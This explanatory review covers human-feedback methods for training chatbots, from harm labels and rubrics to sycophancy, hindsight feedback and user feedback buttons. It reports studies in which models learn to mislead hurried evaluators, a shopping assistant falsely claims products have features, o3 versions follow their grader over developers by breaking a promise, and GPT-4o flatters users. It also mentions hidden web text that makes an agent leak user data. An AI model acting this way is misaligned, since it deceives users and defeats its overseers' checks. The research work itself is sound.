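combined score = helpfulness − λ × cost

The weight λ rises while the average cost of the model's replies is above zero, and falls while it is below zero. Suppose the honey reply has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 3, the refusal has a helpfulness of −1 and a cost of −2, and the warning has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0, the honey reply outscores the refusal 2 to −1. With λ at 1, the refusal outscores the honey reply 1 to −1. The warning has the highest score in both cases.

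Ji and colleagues compared several ways of using the labels to train Alpaca-7B. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Labels used in training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, with safe-or-unsafe labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Helpfulness rankings and harm categories, using the highest category score | 74.0% | 64.5% |
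| Helpfulness rankings and harm categories, using the average category score | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One ranking that combined helpfulness and harm | 65.1% | 68.6% |

Separate rankings did far better than a combined one, but they also required more labels, and the researchers used a different training algorithm for them. Either difference could explain part of the gain.

The comparison with harm categories is cleaner because both types of feedback were used with the same algorithm. There, rankings taught the model more than category labels did. The researchers point out that a reply flagged in several categories isn't necessarily worse than one flagged in a single category. The labels are therefore a poor guide to which reply is worse.

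Labellers agreed 82% of the time on whether a reply was safe, but only 61% to 62% of the time on the rankings. On a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement, the safety labels score about 63% and the rankings 22% to 25%. The rankings were still useful despite being much noisier.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. The honey reply would probably count as physical harm of moderate severity, because a baby with botulism needs professional care. The researchers used the severity ratings to train a filter for harmful content, not to train the chatbot. The filter found 85% of moderate cases, 64% of severe cases and only 47% of minor cases.

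They also had labellers give both separate and combined preferences for the same pairs of replies. Across three versions of Alpaca, separate preferences raised the win rate by 3 to 6 points for helpfulness and by 0.4 to 6 points for harmlessness. These gains are much smaller than in BeaverTails, and the training algorithm again differed. People and AI produced the labels together, which the researchers say made them more consistent, so the dataset's quality doesn't come from people's answers alone.

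### Marking the passage that is wrong

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked labellers to highlight errors in long answers to factual questions. Labellers classified each error as irrelevant or repetitive text, an incorrect or unverifiable statement, or missing information, and had reference passages to check the answers against. In the honey reply, a labeller would highlight the recommendation of honey, leave the advice about milk unmarked and note that a warning was missing.

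An ordinary reward model scores a reply once, after the last word, so the score doesn't show which parts were good or bad. Wu and colleagues instead trained a separate reward model for each type of error. One scored each part of a sentence for relevance, another each sentence for accuracy, and a third the whole answer for completeness. They gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, so the sentence about honey would receive −0.5 and a separate sentence about milk +0.5.

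The same group of workers also compared answers, which makes this an unusually fair test of cost. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65. Workers judged all six pairs from four answers in the comparison task, and examined one answer closely and rewrote it in the marking task.

On 200 test questions, the model trained on marked passages made fewer errors of each type the researchers had named than the model trained on comparisons. People judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. For overall quality, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, with ties in 45%. Chance could easily produce that gap of 61 wins to 49 losses, so people didn't clearly prefer its answers as a whole.

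Another of their experiments tested whether locating a fault helps even without extra labels. The researchers used an existing toxicity detector to train GPT-2, scoring its text either once at the end or after every sentence. When they scored every sentence, each one was rewarded according to how much it raised or lowered the toxicity of the text so far. GPT-2's toxicity score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score per text and 0.081 with a score per sentence. Nobody supplied new judgements, so the additional fall came from knowing where the toxic text was, though it also required running the detector more often.

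Labellers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore trained on whole sentences or parts of sentences instead of the exact highlights. They also found that specific faults were easier to predict than overall preferences. The reward model for completeness was right in 70.9% of comparisons, while the one trained on overall preferences was right in 57.2%.

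Someone still has to choose the error types for each kind of task and decide how much each one matters. When Wu and colleagues left out the relevance model, the average answer grew from about 102 to 179 words, and the language model copied large amounts of text from the reference passages. Giving relevance more weight made answers shorter, less accurate and less complete.

### Comments and corrections

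A comment can identify a fault that isn't on any list. For the honey reply, a labeller could write that babies under one shouldn't have honey because it can cause botulism, and that the reply should say when to call a doctor. A correction would go further and supply the reply that neither candidate gave.

Developers must decide how much of a comment to keep in the training data. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early methods discarded the comment and trained only on the revised answer. Some later methods keep the comment in the training example, so the model can learn how a criticism leads to a correction. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes training a model on answers paired with the comments they received, without converting the comments into scores. A developer can then prompt the model for the kind of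 answer that receives favourable comments.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comments for NVIDIA on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries took part. Three to five people commented on each reply, each writing 50 to 250 words and starting with how helpful the reply was. Other people then edited the reply using the three comments that agreed most. The researchers trained one model to write comments and another to edit replies using them. A chatbot writes a first draft in response to a user's prompt, and these two models improve it.

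This raised an NVIDIA chatbot's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 85.0 to 87.0. To test whether the comments mattered, Wang and colleagues trained a second editing model without them. It scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 for an equivalent model that used comments. Each score could be off by about 1.5 points, so this is modest evidence that comments help with difficult prompts. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4.

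Using more drafts and comments raised the Arena-Hard score to 91.0. Best-of-n selection, with 16 answers and roughly the same amount of generated text, scored 88.5. But replacing the reward model that chose the final answer with a better one then raised the score to 92.7, with no new human comments. That 1.7-point gain is almost as large as the 2 points from the original round of commenting and editing. In a small human test, people preferred the full system's reply for 16 prompts and the original chatbot's for seven, and rated the two about the same for 21.

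The researchers still needed comparisons as well as comments. After learning from human edits, the editing model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. The researchers fixed this by training a Bradley-Terry reward model to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones. The project took far more work than collecting choices, and the researchers did not test what the same labelling time would have achieved if spent only on comparing replies. They excluded unsafe prompts and replies, so the results don't show how well comments teach a model to avoid harm.

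A comment may also affect replies it wasn't meant for. A model that learns from the comment about honey might start warning adults with sore throats about honey, or refuse to put it in a marinade. *RLVF* (2024) tests this with 100 pieces of feedback and finds that existing methods often apply a comment where it isn't relevant. Its own method generates examples of where the comment should and shouldn't apply, then trains the model to change only in the relevant cases. This greatly reduced the problem, although the model followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

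*RLBFF* (2025), also from NVIDIA, turns comments into principles similar to Sparrow's rules. Each principle has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the information is accurate, and a reward model is trained to judge whether a reply satisfies it. Users can then choose which principle the reward model applies. The comment about honey might become "accurate information: no", which is easy to train on but no longer mentions botulism.

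### Scoring guides

A rubric is a scoring guide with several criteria. An evaluator, often a language model, checks each criterion, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a simple formula that adds up the results with a weight for each. If every criterion is either met or not, the score is

rubric score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the honey question, a rubric might give 5 points for warning against honey, 3 for suggesting something safe and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. The honey reply would earn 3 of the 10 points for recommending milk, a score of 0.3, while the refusal would earn nothing. Training on this rubric would favour the dangerous reply, which the labeller rejected. Adding a 10-point criterion for not recommending honey would change the scores to 0.15 for the honey reply and 0.5 for the refusal. Whoever writes a rubric therefore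 has to foresee bad replies as well as describe good ones.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can work out which reply wins from the criteria each one meets, but not the reverse. Feedback on each criterion therefore gives the developer more information than a bare choice. It also makes mistakes easier to trace, because the developer can see which criterion the evaluator got wrong.

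Much of the interest in rubrics comes from the success of training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes efforts to extend this success to open-ended tasks, where no program can do this. Its own method uses rubrics to guide comparisons between replies instead of giving each reply a fixed score.

Many recent rubrics are written by models and tested against existing human choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether they support the original choice. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another uses it to judge replies, and both learn to predict which reply people preferred.

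Such rubrics can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. Given only the choice of the refusal over the honey reply, a model could propose "does not recommend honey for babies" or "does not answer medical questions". Both fit the choice, but they would teach a chatbot very different behaviour. If the model picks the right one, it does so using what it has already learned about babies and honey. The rubric may well improve training, but the improvement comes partly from the model that wrote it or the model that applies it.

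*CDRRM* (2026) says that earlier methods for generating rubrics often produced vague, overlapping criteria. If a rubric lists "accurate", "factually correct" and "free of errors" separately, one mistake could lower a reply's score three times as much as the rubric's author intended.

### Can people give their real reasons?

Comments and explanations are most useful if people know why they prefer a reply. The experiment in which people justified an answer they had rejected gives some reason to doubt that they do. At first, HelpSteer3's editors also often followed their own opinions instead of the comments they were supposed to use.

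But a labeller can give useful feedback without knowing exactly why they made a choice. If they write "This reply recommends honey for a baby", someone else can check that, whether or not it was the reason for their choice. A statement such as "I chose the refusal because it was more polite" is much harder to check, so the doubts about self-reported reasons apply more to explanations of a choice than to marked errors or corrections.

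Reasons can also be most valuable when there are few choices to learn from. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people's corrections to the program's guesses about their preferences helped most after only a few choices, and less as people made more. For films, rejecting wrong guesses hadn't helped, but letting people set the strength of each guess on a five-level scale added 2.6 percentage points.

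### Whose values are in the categories?

A developer who writes rules or categories decides what labellers can record as harm. PKU-SafeRLHF's definition of moderate harm includes the death of an individual, while severe harm has to affect groups, so the honey reply would count as moderate even if it killed a baby.

The political categories involve more obvious value judgements. Under national security, the guidelines count it as moderate harm to undermine the government's credibility or to express a wish to overthrow it without acting on that wish. They also rate organised, unauthorised protests of medium size as moderate harm. BeaverTails lists "Controversial Topics, Politics" among its categories of harm. A labeller who saw nothing wrong with criticising a government would still be expected to apply these definitions.

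Plain comparisons have this problem too, because developers choose the question and labellers answer it according to their own values. Written categories at least let outsiders see some of those values and object to them. Developers can also draw rules from public input, but somebody still has to decide how to word each rule and what to do when two conflict.

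## Does judging an answer on the spot reward answers that only look good?

Rules, marked passages and comments can only record what a person notices while judging. Labellers usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it, before anyone has followed the advice or relied on the facts. The label can therefore depend on when the labeller is asked, as well as how the question is worded.

Suppose a labeller approves every correct answer, and also some wrong ones because they look right. Then

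approval rate = share correct + share wrong × share of wrong answers that pass

If half of a model's answers are correct, and a labeller approves all of those and 40% of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is 70%. Raising accuracy to 60% would raise approval to 76%. Making the wrong answers more convincing, so that the labeller approves 60% of them, would raise approval to 80% without making any more answers correct. Training rewards only approval, so it can favour the second change.

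### Errors in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, including cautious and authoritative ones. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked about 300 of the answers themselves.

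| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. The researchers' percentages seem to be based on only about six errors in the cautious answers and 14 in the authoritative ones, so the exact rates are uncertain. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

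Other people rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). In a related experiment, a factual error lowered an answer's rating much less than a refusal did. Ratings reflected specific errors more closely when people had checked for those errors first. A developer could therefore get more careful judgements by asking about errors first.

### Agreeing with the user

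An answer can also look better than it is because it agrees with the person reading it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this effect in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe how each pair of answers differed on 23 features, then used those differences to predict labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the strongest predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers.

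The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and asked people to choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed with it. To make the test hard, they used a reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tests whether people can spot a persuasive falsehood more than whether they like being agreed with.

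These experiments used models from 2023, and later work attributes less of sycophancy to human labels. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* sorts users' claims by validity. A language model scored how strongly each answer endorsed the claim. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

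| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Most of these preferences are weak. When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Anthropic's labellers favoured agreement much more when the user was right about the facts than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it most for invalid moral claims. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 cases, so individual figures could be off by several points. Still, a reward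 model trained on Chatbot Arena could learn to endorse bad moral judgements, while one trained on Community Alignment probably would not.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each main training stage of three small open models. Their three tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or protected a user's self-image when giving advice. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

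This doesn't rule out some influence from human judgements. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Other language models that had been through preference training themselves wrote many of the example answers, so some sycophancy could have come from earlier human labels. Lambert observes that no open model comes with fully open human preference data, which also suggests that these models learned largely from AI judgements at the preference stage.

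### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read properly in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

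The researchers trained the passage model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests people tend to write.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
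|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, although the models were barely more accurate. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made its mistake easier to find.

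The people with time limits only tested the models. The labels used to train the first reward model came from people with no time limit. The study therefore shows how training can make a hurried check fail, but not what a model would learn from hurried labels.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the passage task. Neither reward model received the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

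The critics gave both the language model and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or correct the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

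Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the language model couldn't see the text it needed. The original figures probably overstate the danger for ordinary RLHF, but the two experiments together suggest that what a judge can check strongly affects what a model learns. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval can encourage a model to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, which include the sycophantic GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

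### Judging after the purchase

More time wouldn't help a labeller whose judgement depends on something that hasn't happened yet. A shopper can rate a chatbot's advice highly, then find that the television they bought lacks the feature they wanted. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot learns to give better advice if the judge sees the outcome before rating the advice.

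Their shopping assistant could see a table of prices and features for three products. The customer couldn't see all of it and had to ask. After the conversation, the customer bought one product or nothing. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a utility of −1. For a suitable product,

utility = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

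A customer who paid $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 would therefore get a utility of 0.8.

A large language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons. In one version, it judged straight after the conversation. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight feedback, it first learned whether the product met the requirement.

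During training on immediate judgements, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. During training with hindsight, both rose. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three products had. The assistant trained on immediate judgements said that two of them had it, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

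The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who bought an item could return it.

| Measure | Immediate judgements | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
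| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they saw the outcome. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that gave honest advice.

A language model supplied the labels for both assistants, and people only tested the finished versions, so the results don't show how much real customers' immediate judgements would have worsened the assistant's behaviour. The setting also makes deception unusually rewarding, because customers can't check a claim until after buying. Similar simulations with restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern, but they shared this design.

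### Can simulated consequences be trusted?

Some real outcomes take years to appear, and others would harm the people involved. Instead of waiting for them, Liang and colleagues propose having a language model simulate what happens next and showing the judge the result.

They argue that the simulation can be trusted because the chatbot can't influence its mistakes by exaggerating. A judge who rates the advice before the outcome relies on beliefs that the chatbot can change during the conversation. The simulator can also make mistakes, but it never sees the conversation. False claims about a television would lead to a bad simulated purchase and a low score.

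However, the chatbot still influences what the customer does. If the simulator overestimates how well an option turns out, training will reward the chatbot for recommending it. Suppose a simulator wrongly predicts that a particular supplement cures insomnia. Judges would approve of recommending the supplement because the simulated patients slept well, and the chatbot would learn to recommend it. Judging in hindsight removes the reward for misleading the judge only if the simulator correctly predicts the consequences that matter.

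The shopping experiment doesn't test this weakness much because the simulator has little to predict. The product table already shows whether a television has 8K resolution, for example. Medical or career advice would require predicting events that depend on many later decisions, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for these cases. For purchases, bookings and software, asking real users again a few days later may be more reliable than simulating the result.

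Some evidence suggests that the benefit of hindsight training extends to other tasks. After training only on shopping conversations, the hindsight model scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate judgements. The differences on a sycophancy test were smaller.

### When a model follows its grader

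Changing when an answer is judged changes which answers get a high score. A separate risk is that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and to do that, whatever its users or developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

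A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer behave the same way when the grader and developer favour the same behaviour. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each saved version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

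| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap in favour of the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The trend was similar but less uniform across 14 coding tests involving trivial choices, such as which style of quotation marks to use, with later versions generally moving further towards the grader's supposed taste and away from that of users or developers. When the documents set users against developers without mentioning a grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

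These results concern reinforcement learning in general, not just training on human labels. Højmark and colleagues define the grader as the automated process that scores a model's outputs. It can be a reward model trained on human judgements, but they didn't test whether RLHF on ordinary conversations has the same effect. Sycophancy can also increase after preference training ends. One of the models Yang and colleagues studied went from echoing users' opinions 82% of the time to 94% during a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

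Hindsight feedback may not solve this problem. A chatbot that aims to satisfy its grader would give honest shopping advice while the grader checks the purchase, but could stop when it finds signs that nobody will check. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training may not help either, because a model that correctly predicts its grader earns the same reward as one that does what its developer intended.

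## What do chatbot feedback buttons collect, and what do companies say they want?

Users can judge a chatbot's answers, as paid labellers do, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They ask about things that matter to them, and they may later learn whether the advice worked, which labellers rarely find out. Users could therefore warn a developer about problems that labellers miss, if the feedback tools let them describe those problems and the developer acts on what they write.

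### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it said it hoped to hear about problems it did not already know about. It was particularly interested in harmful answers that came up in ordinary use rather than in deliberate attacks, and in new risks and ways to reduce them.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe the feedback tools on ChatGPT's website in May 2023. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, which opened a window for written comments. The window also had tick-boxes based on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, three aims that developers often set for assistants. Users who requested a new answer to the same prompt could mark it as better, worse or the same.

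Only the comment box could record a risk that OpenAI had not thought of. A tick-box could show that a user considered an answer harmful, but not why, and the question about new answers didn't mention harm.

OpenAI also ran a contest for longer reports, which users submitted through a form linked from the chat page. Under the rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), three employees scored each report on three equally weighted criteria: whether it helped OpenAI understand realistic harms, was new, and suggested ways to gather feedback from a wider range of people. The contest matched the company's stated aim better than the buttons did. But it closed on 31 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, and offered at most 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for using OpenAI's models in the winner's own software.

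### Who gave feedback, and why

In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people who had used ChatGPT. They recruited them through advertisements on social media and AI forums, and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They first asked people on Prolific whether they used chatbots and had given feedback.

| Type of feedback | Had ever given it | Of those, gave it at least about half the time |
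|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Better, worse or same, after a new answer | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The figures in the last column aren't perfectly comparable. For thumbs and comments, the survey asked how often people gave feedback when they used ChatGPT, but for new answers it counted only the times they had requested one.

Overall, 84.2% of participants had used at least one of the three tools. This figure doesn't measure how common feedback is among all users, because the screening on Prolific favoured people who give it. More than three-quarters of participants were under 35, 63% were men, and more than half lived in Europe outside the UK, compared with fewer than 2% in Asia. About a fifth had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. Cooper and Zafiroglu call the results exploratory and say they don't represent ChatGPT's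 users.

Most people found the tools easy to use. Of the 78 who explained why they had not used them, 27 had not known about them and 21 lacked time or interest. Only one chose the option that feedback would not lead to improvements.

The researchers asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote their most recent one. They gave one point to each reason a person selected and two points to the person's main reason.

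| Reason for writing a comment | Points |
|---|---|
| To contribute to AI development | 159 |
| To comment on a particular use of ChatGPT | 94 |
| To report a technical problem | 74 |
| To suggest features or improvements | 73 |
| To express social or ethical concerns | 32 |
| Other | 15 |

At most 32 of the 152 people selected social or ethical concerns. When the researchers asked what kind of feedback was most useful for improving ChatGPT, people again mentioned technical faults and the quality of answers most often, followed by accuracy. Fewer people mentioned harmful or biased answers.

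Only 17 of the 152 had received a reply or update from OpenAI, and 15 of those were satisfied with it. Nearly half of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reason for writing, possibly because they had no way to find out.

### What the design makes easy

Cooper and Zafiroglu analysed the tools with a framework by the sociologist Jenny Davis that uses six verbs to describe how a design affects what people can do with it.

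| Verb | How it applies to ChatGPT's feedback tools |
|---|---|
| Request | Users sort their comments under helpful, honest and harmless |
| Demand | People must use ChatGPT before they can give feedback |
| Encourage | Thumbs, verdicts on new answers and comments about performance take little effort |
| Discourage | Groups have no way to comment together, and users can't discuss feedback with each other |
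| Refuse | Users can't revise their feedback later |
| Allow | People can still discuss ChatGPT elsewhere, such as on social media |

They conclude that the tools favour quick, individual comments on performance. The interface didn't prevent people from raising ethical concerns, but the researchers think it led users to see their role as helping to improve a product. They also argue that OpenAI first asked for substantial reports about risk, then moved towards data that fitted easily into its training process.

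Individual feedback is especially poor at catching harms that appear only across many answers. If a chatbot advised women to ask for lower salaries than men, each person might find their own advice reasonable, and a thumbs-up from each of them would count in the chatbot's favour. They would discover the pattern only by comparing their answers. People who are affected by ChatGPT but don't use it, such as a teacher marking essays it wrote, can't give feedback through the buttons.

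About a fifth of the survey's respondents had shared feedback elsewhere, most often on Twitter, but only ten people had contacted OpenAI. Cooper and Zafiroglu found no clear way for public discussions to feed back into training. They recommend ongoing discussion between companies and the groups that AI affects, starting before a company has finished its model.

The description of the interface is convincing, but the survey is weaker evidence that the interface caused people to focus on performance. Most respondents used ChatGPT to answer specific questions or generate text, so they may have seen few harmful answers. Someone reporting a harmful answer could also have selected "to contribute to AI development" as their reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give similar users different feedback tools and compare what they report.

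The researchers also say that the tools favour frequent users and people with AI experience. Of their 40 statistical tests for links between people's characteristics, feedback and attitudes, eight were significant after correcting for the number of tests. People who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments, but the link was weak (0.15 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Working in AI made no detectable difference to whether people used the thumbs buttons.

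The case about frequent users is stronger, partly because they have more chances to give ratings. Someone who uses ChatGPT daily and gives a rating half the time produces about 15 ratings a month. Someone who uses it monthly and rates at the same rate produces one every two months. Unless a developer adjusts for this, the first person has 30 times as much influence on the data.

Cooper and Zafiroglu could not see the feedback itself or how OpenAI used it, but they cite one example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The company combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with further labelled comparisons to train reward models, which helped make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent information. Feedback on performance therefore reached training, but the example doesn't show what happened to reports of harm.

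### What a click shares now

The feedback tools have changed since the survey. By May 2024, ChatGPT gave users a list of possible complaints after a thumbs-down instead of an empty comment box, and it sometimes showed them two answers to choose between.

Companies now also explain what they keep when someone presses a feedback button. The main details are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. The table covers products for individuals because business accounts have different rules.

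| Company | How a user can report a harmful answer | What the company collects with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Press thumbs-down, open the list of issues and choose "Safety or Legal concern" | The whole conversation, which it may use for training |
| Anthropic | Press thumbs-down, or email a report about a safety issue | The whole conversation, which it stores for up to five years and may use for training |
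| Google | Press "Bad response" and choose "Offensive / Unsafe" | The conversation, which staff may review and Google keeps for up to three years |

OpenAI explains how to report harm in ChatGPT on a separate help page. Anthropic's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* told users to press thumbs-down. On a newer page, Anthropic asks for safety reports by email, with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem.

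These categories partly answer Cooper and Zafiroglu's criticism, because a user can now label an answer as a safety problem in a few taps. But a user who presses only the first button still gives no reason. The tools also still collect each person's feedback separately, so the company wouldn't notice the difference in salary advice unless it looked for it across many conversations.

A stored conversation contains much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. It may include an earlier correction or complaint that a developer could use to work out why someone pressed thumbs-down.

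Pressing a feedback button can also override a privacy choice. OpenAI's users can opt out of having their chats used for training, but if they then rate an answer, the company may train on that entire conversation. Similarly, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users who have turned off the setting that saves their activity still share up to the last 24 hours of their chats when they send feedback. Users who know this may avoid the buttons when they discuss their health or relationships, where developers might most want to hear about bad advice.

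The policies describe what companies may do with feedback, but not how much of it they use in training or whether they give a safety report more weight than a complaint about tone.

Some users dislike being asked to compare answers. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of having to choose between two wrong answers. In another post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user objected to unpaid testing and reported deleting the chat whenever the question appeared. We can't tell from two posts how common these reactions are. But if people choose at random to get past the question, their labels look the same as considered preferences.

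OpenAI has also created separate channels for specialists. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that in 2023, OpenAI's programme for security researchers paid up to $20,000 for a flaw but excluded problems with the model's behaviour. OpenAI said it excluded these because they were not separate bugs it could fix directly, and it directed such reports to another form.

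A later programme, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, does reward some reports about model behaviour. It covers, for example, hidden text on a website that makes an AI agent leak its user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that getting a model to break its content rules doesn't qualify unless there is a clear effect on safety or abuse. These rules suit faults that an expert can demonstrate repeatedly better than harms that ordinary users notice gradually.

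### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

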